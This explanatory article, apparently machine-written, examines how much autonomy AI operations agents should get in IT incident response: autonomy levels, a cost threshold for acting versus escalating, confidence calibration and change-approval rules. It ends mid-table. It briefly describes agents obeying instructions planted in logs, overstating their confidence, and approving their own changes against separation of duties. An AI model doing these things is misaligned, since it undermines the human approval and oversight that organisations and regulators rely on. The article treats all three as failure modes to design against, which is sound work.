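# How far to trust autonomous AI agents in IT operations: tools, change windows, approval and documentation

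## What an operations agent does and what limits it

Shops, banks and booking sites run on many programs that call one another over a network. When one fails, an on-call engineer has to find and repair the fault while customers wait. An operations agent is an AI system, today usually a large language model connected to other software, that takes on part of this work. It pursues an operational goal by choosing which queries to run and, where its owners allow, which actions to take on a running service.

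Engineers already had software for parts of the job. Most older tools in this field, called AIOps (artificial intelligence for IT operations), follow a fixed path. They take in telemetry (the measurements, logs and request traces that a running system emits) and produce a score, a label or a ranking of suspected causes. In their survey of the field, *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue that agents are new because they work in a loop, where each result influences which query comes next. An agent that finds slow responses can request traces, inspect a recent deployment if several explanations remain, or stop and hand over to a person if the evidence is inconclusive.

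### One incident, six stages

An incident is a period in which a service fails, or credibly threatens to fail, to meet its agreed level of performance. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a payment service whose team releases a new version with no size limit on its cache (a store of recently used data in memory). As memory fills, the program pauses more and more often to clear out unused data, and payments slow down. The checkout program gets no answer in time and tries again, which adds traffic and slows payments further, until response times breach the owners' target.

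The alert that reaches the engineer is a symptom, and the abandoned orders are the impact. The survey defines the root cause as the earliest condition in the investigated chain of causes that an operator could have acted on, which in this case is the configuration of the release. The root cause need not be the first event in time or the component with the most alarming graph.

The survey divides incident handling into six stages: detect, triage, localize, diagnose, mitigate and learn. Detection establishes that response times are abnormal, when the problem began and how severe it is. Triage groups related alerts, rates their severity and assigns an owner. The memory leak may well set off alerts in both payments and checkout. Triage should combine these into one incident for the payment team, so that two teams don't investigate separately with half of the evidence each.

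Localization ranks the places where the cause may lie. Retries can make an affected service look worse than the service causing the problem, so checkout may show the more dramatic failure although nothing is wrong with it. Diagnosis explains the mechanism, with evidence. For instance, the agent should rule out a surge of customers, which can also raise memory use and slow payments. If a few copies of the service still run the old version, one query can separate the two explanations, because a surge should put pressure on old and new copies alike, while a leak should affect only the new ones.

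Mitigation restores the service. In the example, restarting a copy of the payment service lowers response times only temporarily, because it empties the memory but leaves the fault in the release, and the cache begins to fill again. An agent that checked response times five minutes after the restart would wrongly record a success. Only a rollback, which returns the service to its state before the change, removes the cause. Even after a rollback, as Zhao and colleagues point out, recovery is complete only when response times and the queues of waiting work are back to an acceptable state.

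Learning turns a verified outcome into something that helps next time, such as a new test, a new monitor or an improved written procedure. Verification matters because if the record of this incident wrongly gives the restart as the cure, the next responder, human or machine, will have a reason to repeat the mistake.

### From reading to changing

The agent in this example only reads from the system through the diagnosis stage, while the restart and the rollback change it. The distinction between reading and changing is the most important one in the process, and commercial products make it too. Azure SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent is Microsoft's operations agent for its Azure cloud, and Microsoft's *Execute mitigations* divides the agent's commands into two types. Read commands, such as listing virtual machines, run immediately without approval. Write commands, such as restarting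 a web application, modify a resource.

The division between reading and writing is not sharp. Zhao and colleagues place test tools between the two: health checks, replayed traffic and experiments that someone has approved beforehand. A second survey, *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), which also covers computer networks, splits writing into proposing and executing. An agent may draft the rollback, down to the exact command, without having permission to run it. Actions also alter the evidence, so a hasty repair can make the diagnosis harder. For example, restarting the payment service wipes the memory contents that would have shown an engineer which objects had piled up.

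Zhao and colleagues define five levels of authority for agents, based on the strongest action a system takes without a new human decision.

| Level | What the system may do | In the payment incident | What the human does | Minimum safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, offline analytic | Score, classify or rank the data it receives | Ranks the payment service as chief suspect | Interprets the result and acts | Valid data, calibrated scores |
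| L1, copilot | Retrieve, summarize, explain, recommend | Summarizes the alerts and suggests a rollback | Selects the evidence and carries out every step | Citations, stated uncertainty |
| L2, read-only investigator | Choose its own queries, one after another | Traces the slowdown to the release | Approves the conclusion and all changes | Read-only tools, query budget, audit log, stopping rule |
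| L3, supervised operator | Prepare an action, or execute it after explicit approval | Prepares the rollback and runs it once an engineer agrees | Authorizes the action | Preview, checks before the action, a way back |
| L4, bounded closed loop | Detect, investigate and execute reversible actions from a pre-approved list | Rolls the release back by itself, if rollbacks are on the list | Writes the policy and reviews exceptions | Trial on a small share of traffic, checks after the action, kill switch |

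As the level rises, human work shifts to before the incident. At L1, a person does everything that touches the service. At L4, the decisive human work is choosing in advance which actions go on the list and under which conditions, which requires imagining situations that have not happened yet. The choice of level depends on how well people understand the problem, how far they can trust the documentation, how much harm an error would do and whether anyone is free to check.

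Bilal and colleagues describe each rung of their own autonomy ladder by its read tools, its write tools and its gates, which are checks the agent cannot bypass. This is a useful addition to the five levels because one L4 system can be much more dangerous than another, for example if the first may reroute all traffic and the second may restart a single program.

### Capability and authority

An agent's capability is what it can work out or do if given the means, and its authority is what it is allowed to do. People easily confuse the two because they tend to rise together in human organizations, where an engineer who diagnoses problems well is given the passwords. In software they are set separately. Zhao and colleagues insist that an agent's level depends on its operational behaviour, not on the size of the model, the fluency of its text or the number of agents working together.

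Their notation makes the point compactly. At each step the agent draws a decision d from a policy π:

d ~ π(B, O, G, K, T, P)

B stands for the agent's current view of the candidate causes, O for its observations, G for the map of service dependencies, K for its operational knowledge, T for its tools and P for its permissions. A decision can be a query, a test, an action, a request for human help or a decision to stop. An action must belong to the set allowed without a new human decision. More evidence makes B more precise but doesn't add to that set. Even if a highly capable model at L2 identifies the release as the cause with certainty, it must leave the rollback to somebody else.

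Some older automation has the opposite combination, with the power to change a production system but no ability to diagnose a failure. *Change enablement in the cloud*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes groups of servers that repair themselves by replacing any server that fails a health check with a new one built from a stored image. In the payment incident, such a group might keep replacing full servers with new ones built from the same faulty release.

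Azure SRE Agent's authority can vary by task while its ability stays the same. Microsoft's *Run modes* distinguishes permissions, which determine whether the agent can reach a resource, from run modes, which determine whether it must ask before acting. The agent can act only if both allow it. Microsoft recommends having the agent ask first on security alerts and act autonomously on incidents in test environments and daily health checks.

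Evidence of what an agent can do does not directly show how much authority it should have. A test on recorded incidents measures whether an agent finds causes, not what would happen if it acted on them. Bilal and colleagues find that the evidence is fairly strong for reading and diagnosis but much less complete as systems approach configuration change and execution, which they call a capability-assurance gap. Most builders have so far withheld write authority from their agents. Only two of the 22 language-model systems that Zhao and colleagues audited had it.

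### Runbooks, kinds of change and the calendar

Operations agents enter organizations that already have rules for human engineers. Much of the practical knowledge is in runbooks, which are written procedures for diagnosing or fixing a known kind of incident. AWS's *OPS07-BP03 Use runbooks to perform procedures* recommends that a runbook state the desired outcome, the tools and special permissions required, the steps, what to do when a step fails and whom to call. The guidance also advises teams to have a colleague run the procedure before they publish it, and its template includes fields for the author and the date of the last update. Microsoft's papers call such a document a troubleshooting guide, while AWS's *OPS07-BP04 Use playbooks to investigate issues* reserves "playbook" for the steps that find a cause and "runbook" for the steps that then mitigate it.

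The same AWS guidance on runbooks warns against letting them become outdated as the system changes. Suppose the payment team has a runbook, written for an earlier, different fault, that prescribes a restart whenever memory runs high. An agent that follows it will hide the new fault. This is why documentation confidence matters, meaning the probability that a written procedure is correct and still applies to the current system. Someone who has worked on the service for years may sense that a runbook is out of date, but an agent needs written clues. Zhao and colleagues therefore want every runbook to state its owner, the versions it applies to, its assumptions and the date someone last validated it.

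A second body of rules concerns changes. Many IT departments follow ITIL, a set of guidance on managing IT services. According to AWS's *Change enablement in ITIL®4*, ITIL defines a change as adding, modifying or removing anything that could affect a service, directly or indirectly. Organizations usually sort changes into three kinds.

A standard change is a low-risk, repeatable type of change that is approved in advance, so each instance needs no new approval. *Types of change management for ITSM teams*, by the software vendor Atlassian, gives the example of replacing a failing router with an identical working one. A normal change isn't pre-approved and must be assessed first. Metro State University's *Change Enablement* matches the assessment to the risk and mentions peer review and automated tests as alternatives to a board. An emergency change responds to an outage or security threat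 that cannot wait. It still needs approval, but AWS's *Change Management categories and priorities* describes a smaller group with the authority to accept risk making the decision quickly.

An L4 agent's list of pre-approved actions is in effect a list of standard changes. The organization has to decide beforehand whether the payment rollback belongs on it. If the team has approved "return to the previous release" as a type of change, the agent can proceed. If not, the rollback is probably an emergency change and the agent has to ask a human. The decision is harder because, as AWS concedes, not every change can easily be undone. For example, a release that also altered the structure of the payment database may not roll back cleanly.

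Change windows and change freezes also limit when an agent can act. A change window is a period when an organization permits changes to its production systems, and a change freeze is a period when it forbids them except in declared emergencies. AWS offers a tool called Change Calendar for both. A calendar can be open by default, blocking changes only during listed events, or closed by default, permitting changes only during those events. The documentation gives two reasons for closing a calendar: high demand, as during a marketing promotion, and thin staffing, as during holidays.

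Mastercard's Merchant Cloud stops changes to its payment software before the holiday shopping season to keep the payment gateway stable on peak days (Benson, 2024, *Holiday code freeze best practices to help your development team*). Rezolve, which supplies software to retailers, announced a similar freeze for Black Friday, with exceptions only after its approval board reviews each case.

A change freeze reduces the number of faulty releases, but it does not help with a slow leak that went live the week before, and it can get in the way of fixing it. AWS's *Implement change controls for Automation* explains how to connect a change calendar to automated runbooks so that they run only in permitted periods. The setting covers all such automations in an account, so a closed calendar would stop an urgent rollback as well as a new feature, unless the team had arranged an exception.

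### Three groups of limits

An operations agent has technical, business and operational limits. They need different remedies, and a better model would fix relatively few of them.

An agent's technical limits come from its tools, its telemetry and model error. An agent sees only what its tools expose. Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents*, note that cloud providers give customers a thin management layer and do not expose the internals. When they tested agents on Azure, an agent restricted to the command line could not consult the dashboard of regional outages, which existed only in the web portal. Telemetry also has gaps. Systems keep only a sample of their traces, clocks disagree, and some measurements arrive after the decision. An agent cannot recover missing data by reasoning, so it should request another measurement or report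 that it cannot tell which of the remaining causes is correct. Model error is the only one of the three limits that better models reduce. It includes giving plausible explanations with no data behind them and obeying instructions that an attacker has planted in a log.

Business risks and obligations limit what an agent may do. The business loses orders every minute that payments are slow, so there is reason to act quickly, but also to be careful, because a wrong action can spread the damage to healthy services. Engineers call the possible extent of that damage the blast radius. Contracts may promise customers a level of service or notice before maintenance. Law and company policy may also require separation of duties, which means that whoever makes a change may not approve it. An agent that writes and approves its own rollback breaks that rule, even if the rollback is good.

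The operational limits are the calendar, the documentation and the staff. They are the most ordinary limits and the easiest to overlook in a demonstration, where the runbook is up to date, no change freeze is in effect and an engineer is at the screen. Staffing affects L3 most, because L3 needs someone awake who can judge a proposed action. If the agent finishes its diagnosis at three in the morning, checkout keeps retrying and the rollback waits until the engineer has woken up, logged in and read enough to approve it.

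## Theory: when an agent should act alone and when it should ask

An agent that has diagnosed the payment fault at three in the morning can roll back the release on its own or wake an engineer and wait. Designers of cockpits and control rooms faced the same choice long before language models existed, and two texts from around 2000 contain most of the theory. One covers how much of a task to give to a machine, and the other covers how software should choose between acting, asking and doing nothing.

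### A level of automation for each function

Sheridan and Verplank described automation in 1978 as a ladder of ten levels, and Inagaki's *Adaptive Automation* (2003) reprints a simplified version. At level 1 the human does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before acting. At level 7 the computer acts first and then informs the human, and at level 10 it ignores the human. Inagaki holds that the human is in authority only up to level 5. An L3 operations agent corresponds to level 5 and an L4 agent to about level 7.

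An L2 agent, which investigates freely but changes nothing, has no clear place on this ladder. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) solves this problem by splitting the work into four functions, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. An L2 agent then has high automation in the first two functions and none in the last.

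Inagaki says a committee of the US National Research Council applied this scheme to air traffic control. The committee wanted high automation for acquiring and analysing information, since radar and weather systems already handled most of this. It wanted human controllers to keep making the decisions, apart from certain decision aids. It recommended a high level of automation for decisions that carried little risk, but a low level when the risk was high.

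The scheme is more useful as a vocabulary for designers than as a way to predict how people will perform. In a response to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The scheme also doesn't set a numerical threshold for "high risk".

Inagaki doubts that a human can have the final say on every occasion, though this is a common principle in the field. If an engine fails during takeoff, the pilots have one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand it, decide and start braking. He quotes the engineer William Rouse, who argued that people have the least attention to spare for an automated aid when they need it most. Inagaki concludes that qualitative discussion cannot settle who should have authority, so he turns to simulations and mathematical models. In one simulation of an emergency procedure in a nuclear plant,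 the best level depended on what the designers wanted to minimize, because level 6 gave the shortest expected completion time but level 7 put the least mental load on the operators.

### Acting, asking and doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gives a way to calculate whether an agent should act alone or ask. Its example is LookOut, a program that read incoming email and offered to create calendar appointments. LookOut estimated the probability p that the user wanted an appointment from the text of the message. The program could act or not, and the user could want an appointment or not, which gives four possible outcomes. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how good it is.

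Let b be the gain from acting rather than not acting when the user wants the service, and c the harm from acting when the user does not. Acting is better on average if pb is greater than (1 − p)c. The two are equal at the threshold

p* = c / (b + c)

The program should act when the probability that the user wants the action is above p*. This threshold is 0.9 if an unwanted action does nine times as much harm as a wanted one does good, and 0.5 if the harm and good are equal. Horvitz notes that the threshold is lower for a user in a hurry, who loses more when the program fails to help, and higher for a user deep in another task, who suffers more from an interruption.

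Horvitz then added a third option, asking the user. Asking is usually less harmful than taking an action the user doesn't want, but not as good as immediately taking one the user does want. This option replaces the single threshold with two. The program does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the higher one.

Unlike with LookOut, the main uncertainty for an operations agent is whether its action will work, since everybody wants the outage to end. An error can also do much more harm than opening an unwanted calendar window.

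### A rule for operations

The same reasoning gives a simple rule for an agent that has an action ready. It needs four quantities:

- p, the probability that the action is right
- L, the loss if the action is wrong and somebody or something carries it out
- w, the cost of waiting for a person
- q, the probability that the person catches a wrong action

If the agent acts alone, it loses L whenever the action is wrong, so the expected loss is (1 − p)L. If it asks, it always pays w, and it still loses L when the action is wrong and the reviewer misses the error. The expected loss of asking is w + (1 − p)(1 − q)L. Subtracting the second loss from the first shows that the agent should act alone only if

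(1 − p)qL < w

The left side is the average loss that a review prevents, and the right side is the cost of the review. Solving for p gives p > 1 − w/(qL).

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same threshold for the special case of a reviewer who is always right (q = 1), where the threshold is one minus the ratio of the two costs. The paper proves that this is the only threshold that minimizes expected cost if the agent's estimate of p is accurate.

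The rule includes all four factors that determine the level of autonomy. How well people understand the problem and how far they can trust the documentation together determine p. L is the harm an error would do. Whether a person is available determines w and also affects q, because a reviewer who has just woken up or has five other alerts open will miss more.

*When Should a DevOps Agent Act Without Human Approval*, a practitioner article for software teams, lists similar factors: reversibility, blast radius, the agent's confidence and time sensitivity. Reversibility and blast radius are components of L, confidence is an estimate of p, and time sensitivity is w. Documentation is not a separate factor in the list, although an agent can be confident because it has read an outdated runbook.

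The size of a change is a poor guide to L. PagerDuty, which sells software for alerting on-call engineers, points out on its engineering blog that one changed line in billing code can be riskier than a much larger documentation update.

### A worked example

The following figures are invented. An outage costs $500 a minute. A reviewer needs 10 minutes to log in, read the evidence and decide, so w is $5,000. The reviewer catches nine out of ten wrong actions, so q is 0.9.

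| Action and circumstances | L | Wait | w | Act alone only if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration change, daytime | $200,000 | 10 min | $5,000 | 97.2% |
| Restart, daytime | $8,000 | 10 min | $5,000 | 30.6% |
| Configuration change, night | $200,000 | 40 min | $20,000 | 88.9% |
| Configuration change, night, damage runs on | $800,000 | 40 min | $20,000 | 97.2% |

The agent should restart the service without asking even if the restart will probably fail, because a failed restart is only slightly worse than waiting for an answer. It should make the configuration change without asking only if it is almost certain the change will help.

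At night the reviewer takes 40 minutes and the loss from waiting quadruples. The threshold for the change falls from 97.2 to 88.9 percent, so an agent that is 92 percent sure should ask during the day but act alone at night. But the absent reviewer is often the person who would have noticed the damage and stopped it. If a wrong change now does harm for 40 minutes instead of 10, L may quadruple too. That would return the threshold to 97.2 percent, because it depends only on the ratio of w to qL. The reviewer's absence is therefore a reason to act alone only when the loss from waiting grows by a larger factor than the loss from errors.

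The restart shows how easily a team can get L wrong. When a restart fails, the outage continues and the agent has to call somebody anyway. Of the $8,000 in the table, $5,000 would be for the ten extra minutes of outage. At night the extra outage lasts 40 minutes, so the same failure costs $23,000 and the threshold is 3.4 percent. A team that left L at $8,000 would get a threshold below zero, so the agent should restart the service even if the restart had no chance of working.

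The rule also covers only one decision at a time. Five low-risk restarts in a row can each satisfy it while the outage continues, so the agent also needs a separate limit on the number of attempts. Bilal and colleagues include such execution budgets in the operational assurance contract they propose for each level of autonomy.

### Two ways to be wrong

An agent that follows a runbook can fail because it misdiagnosed the fault, or because it diagnosed the fault correctly but the runbook is wrong. So p is the probability that the diagnosis is right multiplied by documentation confidence.

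Suppose the diagnosis is right with probability 0.95 and documentation confidence is 0.90. Then p, their product, is 0.855, which is below the night-time threshold of 0.889. If documentation confidence is 0.99, p is 0.94 and the agent may act. Only the upkeep of the runbook differs between the two cases. If documentation confidence were 0.88, even a certain diagnosis would not be enough, so a better model could not fix the problem, although it might help find the error in the runbook.

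Multiplying the two numbers is correct only if the second one holds for incidents in which the diagnosis is right, so an average over all incidents can mislead. A runbook may be correct 99% of the time over a year but only 80% of the time in the week after a major release, when it no longer matches the system. The payment fault came from a release, so p would be 0.76 with that week's figure rather than 0.94, and the agent should ask.

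The two kinds of error may also have a common cause. If the estimates of 0.95 for the diagnosis and 0.90 for the runbook are plain averages, the chance that both are right can lie anywhere between 0.85 and 0.90. It reaches 0.90 if every wrong diagnosis occurs in a case where the runbook is also wrong. A chance of 0.90 just passes the 88.9 percent threshold, while the product of the two estimates, 0.855, fails it. Teams therefore need records of whether the whole action worked, in addition to separate scores for diagnosis and documentation.

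### Estimating p

An agent has to estimate p. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in the estimate raises the expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it more. Overstating p by ten percentage points has the same effect as lowering the threshold by ten points. With the night-time figures, an agent with this bias would start acting alone when its true chance of being right was only 78.9 percent. At that point, acting alone loses about $42,200 on average, while asking loses about $24,200.

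They also tested how eight language models make this choice. Each model predicted a recorded human decision, such as whether a lender approved a loan or whether a hotel guest cancelled a booking. It was then shown its prediction and chose whether to implement it or hand the case to a human. In most runs the researchers gave the model a simple statistical rule's accuracy on such cases, so that they could separate the model's caution from its estimate of its own accuracy.

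The models differed widely in how readily they handed over cases. The researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model would hand over half of its cases. It was 53 percent for GPT-5-mini and above 100 percent for two other models, which would therefore hand over most cases even with a perfect prediction. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted this threshold.

When the researchers withheld the accuracy figure, the models overestimated their own accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. Averages hid some of the error. GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80 percent on average, close to the actual 78 percent, but in individual conditions its estimates were up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments.

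Hotel bookings differ from outages, and several of these models are small, so the figures do not transfer to a current operations agent. The experiments on correcting the models are more informative. Telling the small model Qwen3.5-9B that an error was four times as bad as a handover raised its share of correct choices only from 62.0 to 63.9 percent. When the model also used extended reasoning, the share rose to 78.8 percent. After the researchers trained it to write out the calculation, it chose correctly in almost every case, including on a dataset unseen in training. But when they removed the accuracy figure from the prompt, the trained model made one up, and its score fell to about 84 percent. Models can learn the arithmetic of the rule, but obtaining p is still difficult.

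Agents that work in several steps are also overconfident. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compares three ways of prompting agents for their confidence, and in all three the stated confidence was consistently higher than the actual success rate. The paper attributes this to the fact that agents tend to justify an action once they have committed to it. The scores were still useful for ranking cases by certainty. A team could therefore keep the ranking and replace the stated numbers with measured ones, for instance by counting how often the agent was right when it claimed 95 percent.

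*ARGUS* (2026), an agent that diagnoses incidents on the Kubernetes container platform, computes a confidence label with a fixed rule instead of asking the model. The rule uses the share of tool calls that succeeded and the number of other sources the agent found. This prevents a fluent explanation from raising the label. However, the label measures how much evidence the agent collected, not how likely its conclusion is to be right. The agent cites runbooks among its sources, so an outdated one could raise the label.

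Teams often estimate p from approval rates. *When Should a DevOps Agent Act Without Human Approval* suggests that a type of action is ready for more autonomy when humans approve about 95 percent of proposals unchanged, but it also advises teams to track whether the outcome was correct. PagerDuty tracks a similar rate for its agents' code changes. The approval rate equals p only if reviewers catch every error. If they catch half, an agent that is right 90 percent of the time gets 95 percent approval, because half of its errors are approved. In the night-time example, a true p of 0.90 is barely above the threshold, while 0.95 would be well above it. Outcomes take longer to collect than approvals, but they are better evidence of p.

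A test of judgement must also count both acting wrongly and asking needlessly, since an agent that always asks does no damage but saves no work. *AgentAbstain* (2026) therefore builds its tasks in pairs. In one version, the agent has everything it needs and should act. The other version adds exactly one circumstance that makes acting wrong. The agent may be able to see this circumstance at the start or may discover it only while working.

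### Imperfect reviewers

The rule accounts only for reviewers missing wrong actions, but reviewers also reject correct ones. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) proposes a criterion for choosing whether a human or a machine should detect failures, and it requires the miss and false-alarm rates of both.

False rejections make asking more expensive. Suppose the night-time reviewer rejects one right action in five, and each rejection prolongs the outage by two hours, which costs $60,000. The threshold then falls from 88.9 to 83.3 percent, so the agent with p = 0.855, which had to ask before, should now act alone. This is an extreme case, and if the reviewer rejects one right action in twenty and the outage lasts only 40 minutes longer, the threshold falls by just half a percentage point.

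The threshold also falls when the reviewer misses more errors, because asking then prevents fewer losses. With q = 0.5, it is 80 percent at night. A reviewer might well miss an error in the runbook if they consult the same runbook. For p = 0.855, acting alone would lose $29,000 on average and asking would lose $34,500. The rule favours acting alone only as the less bad of two options, so the team should improve the review or find a safer action. Experiments are needed to measure how many errors real reviewers catch, and the 0.9 in the example may be too high.

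### Rare disasters

The most uncertain number in the rule is L. The example uses a single figure, but a wrong action can have many outcomes, and an unlikely one may account for most of the average loss. Suppose a wrong rollback usually costs $20,000, but one in a thousand destroys payment records at a cost of $50 million. The average loss is then about $70,000, and the daytime threshold is 92.1 percent. If one wrong rollback in a hundred destroys the records, the average loss is about $520,000 and the threshold is 98.9 percent.

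No ordinary team has the data to tell these two cases apart. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one in a thousand wrong rollbacks causes a disaster, a team would need to observe about 3,000 of them without one. Minimizing the average loss is also the wrong goal if the company could not survive a loss of $50 million. Sheridan and Parasuraman use expected value but also discuss other decision criteria. One simple alternative is to exclude any action whose worst credible outcome the company could not absorb, however high p is.

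### Limits that the agent may not weigh

That exclusion takes the action off the list of those the agent may perform without a new human decision, rather than giving it a high value of L. The agent compares losses only for the actions that remain. Law and company policy belong in the first step, when actions are excluded. The permissions and run modes of Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent follow the same order.

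If a legal duty is treated as one more cost, an agent may break it whenever compliance is expensive enough. Suppose a company sets a penalty of $50,000 for breaking the rule against approving one's own changes. If downtime costs $500 a minute, breaking the rule becomes cheaper once the wait for a second person exceeds 100 minutes. The rule would then no longer bind the agent in long, expensive outages, although the people who imposed it never agreed to such an exception.

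The calculation also leaves out one purpose of approval. It accounts for catching errors, which q measures, but not for making a second person answerable for the change, which remains a purpose even if p is 1. L includes only the loss to the company that runs the agent, while many laws protect customers or the public, whose losses the company has no right to trade against its own outage.

Fixed limits also have the practical advantage of not depending on the agent's estimates. An overconfident agent can wrongly conclude that it has met the threshold for acting alone, but it still cannot take an action that it lacks permission to take.

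Unlike the law, company policy is something the company can change. The people who write the policy should weigh the trade-offs in advance, when they have time and the authority to decide. The agent should not reopen the question during an incident. Microsoft's *Set autonomy boundaries and human control points* takes this approach to production deployments. It requires every change an agent starts there to pass an approval gate, however well the team has tested the agent's instructions, and describes this as a compliance requirement in most regulated environments.

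Such limits are expensive when the agent is right. If it has correctly identified the faulty release but policy forbids it to act, the 40-minute wait costs $20,000 and prevents no harm. Each limit is therefore worth checking for a good justification. *When Should a DevOps Agent Act Without Human Approval* proposes permanently requiring human approval for changes to production databases or security settings, and for actions that could lose data or affect a large share of capacity at once, regardless of the agent's record. In all these cases L is very large or hard to estimate, so the list fits the theory well.

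The article's last item, which requires approval for any action during a declared major incident because a wrong action can do more harm then, is harder to defend. Waiting also does more harm during a major incident, and if both harms rise in proportion, the threshold does not change. The article itself says that automatic action may be right in some urgent cases, such as a memory leak that will crash a program within 90 seconds.

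### Holding the situation until a person arrives

An agent can often act and ask at the same time, by taking a small, reversible step that limits the damage while it calls a person. Horvitz similarly recommended "doing less" under uncertainty, but doing it correctly. When his LookOut system could not identify the date of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user.

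In the payment incident, the agent could switch off the automatic retries in checkout and direct as many payments as possible to the copies that still run the old release. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that this step reduces the cost of the outage from $500 to $100 a minute but carries an expected loss of $500. The 40-minute wait then costs $4,500 in total instead of $20,000. The table gives the expected losses at night, with L at $200,000 and q at 0.9.

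| Choice | p = 0.855 | p = 0.94 |
|---|---|---|
| Act alone | $29,000 | $11,900 |
| Ask and wait | $22,900 | $21,200 |
| Hold, then ask | $7,400 | $5,700 |

Holding is the best choice in both columns. It raises the threshold for the full rollback from 88.9 to 97.5 percent, because waiting now does little harm. A team that has a good holding action gains much less from letting its agent make risky changes alone.

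A holding action still changes a running service, so it must be on the list of permitted actions and pass the rule with its own p and L. The agent must be able to undo it, and it should leave the evidence intact. A restart is therefore a poor choice for a memory leak, because it clears the memory that would help explain the leak. For some incidents no such action exists, for example when the only way to stop the damage is to shut the service down.

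The team also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight*, the documentation for an agent from a company that makes messaging software for connected devices, gives a default wait of five minutes, after which the agent continues with the action if nobody has responded. When nobody is there to respond, this loses w + (1 − p)L, which is always more than acting at once would have lost. The team can change the setting so that the agent skips or cancels the action instead.

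Elastic, which sells software for searching and monitoring data, argues for the opposite default in a blog post. It says a request should have a deadline and become void when it expires, because the evidence that justified it may no longer hold.

An agent can be right to act without a reply when waiting is certain to be disastrous and the action is well understood. Inagaki describes a system for combat aircraft that warns the pilot of an imminent collision with the ground and pulls the aircraft up if the pilot does not react. A slow payment service rarely meets these conditions. If the on-call engineer does not answer, the agent can leave the holding action in place and call the next person on the rota.

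## Rules: when a change may be made and who must approve it

A bank cannot freely decide what its operations agent may do when its payment service fails. European law requires the bank to separate the approval of changes from requesting and making them. Its contracts with the card networks require a documented approval, and auditors may later ask for the record. Most of these rules are older than AI agents, but they cover changes no matter who makes them, including an agent's rollback.

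### What the rule texts require

ITIL is the least binding of these texts, because companies choose whether to adopt it. In ITIL 4, change enablement aims to make as many changes as possible succeed by assessing their risks, authorizing them and managing a schedule. The person or group that authorizes a change is the "change authority", and an organization can name a different one for each type of change. If the payment rollback counts as a standard change, ITIL does not require anyone to review it individually.

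US federal agencies must apply SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and many companies apply it voluntarily. Under control CM-3, each organization decides which types of change the control covers. It must then review each proposed change of those types, approve or reject it after considering the effects on security and privacy, and keep a record. CM-3 can cover operational procedures as well as software and settings. A runbook is an operational procedure, so an agent that rewrites one after an incident may need approval.

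Control CM-5 restricts who can make changes, and NIST lists change windows among the ways to do this. An optional addition, dual authorization, requires two qualified people to approve and implement a change. Both are accountable for the result, and NIST suggests rotating the duty among staff to reduce the risk of collusion.

How much of this applies depends on how much harm a security failure would do, which NIST grades as low, moderate or high impact. According to CSF Tools' reference page *CM-3*, moderate- and high-impact systems need testing before a change, but only high-impact systems need software that blocks a change until the approvals have arrived. Organizations can also restrict changes in circumstances they define, which could cover a change freeze, but no impact level requires this. The U.S. Department of Education's *Configuration Management Standards* (2025) use the same impact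 levels, applying CM-3 to moderate- and high-impact systems and CM-5 to all. NIST's baseline table does not require dual authorization for access to a system at any level.

European financial firms face a stricter rule on who approves changes. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), known as the Digital Operational Resilience Act, sets uniform requirements for the information systems of financial entities. (Its abbreviation, DORA, is also the name of an unrelated research programme on software delivery.) Under *Article 9.4(e)*, as reproduced by myctrl.tools, firms must record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify all changes in a controlled manner.

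Article 17 of the EU's 2024 technical standards, available on EUR-Lex, requires the function that approves a change to be independent of the functions that request and implement it. The firm must document the purpose, scope, timeline and expected outcome of each change, test it, and specify in advance how to abort it or recover from it and who is responsible for doing so. For urgent changes, the article requires safeguards and a procedure to document, assess and approve them after implementation. A European bank may therefore make an urgent repair before approving it, if these safeguards and this procedure are already in place.

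The recital that explains Article 17, reprinted in Springlex's *Article 17 ICT change management* (2024), states that the separation is meant to prevent conflicts of interest and ensure that changes are evaluated objectively. It also states that changes carry risks regardless of their scale. Some smaller firms have lighter duties. Springlex's *Article 38 ICT project and change management* (2024) shows that they must still record, test and approve all changes, but Article 17's requirement for an independent approver does not apply to them.

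Companies that handle card data must also follow PCI DSS, a security standard that the card networks enforce through contracts. Under requirement 6.5.1 of version 4, a company must document the reason for every change to a production system and the change's effect on security, obtain documented approval from authorized parties, test the change, and have a procedure for returning to a secure state if it fails. Requirement 6.5.4 separates roles between test and production environments, so that only reviewed and approved changes go live. A company may be able to use the same evidence for several of these regimes. The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 CM-5* matches the NIST control to eight controls in PCI DSS, including 6.5.1.

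Section 404 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the managers of listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting, and at larger companies an outside auditor must also examine those controls. The Act has no rule on approving software changes, but where software calculates revenue, the controls include deciding who can change it. Auditors therefore test whether a company follows its own change procedure, usually by picking a sample of changes and asking for the request, the test results and an approval by somebody other than the developer. If the payment service feeds the company's accounts, the agent's rollback can end up in that sample.

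| Rule | Approval | Independent second party | Test | Way back | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITIL 4 | Yes, in advance for standard changes | Organization decides | Organization decides | Organization decides | Yes |
| NIST CM-3 and CM-5 | Yes, for the types of change the organization selects | Only with optional dual authorization | Moderate and high impact | Not in these two controls | Yes |
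| EU resilience act, Article 17 | Yes, afterwards in emergencies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
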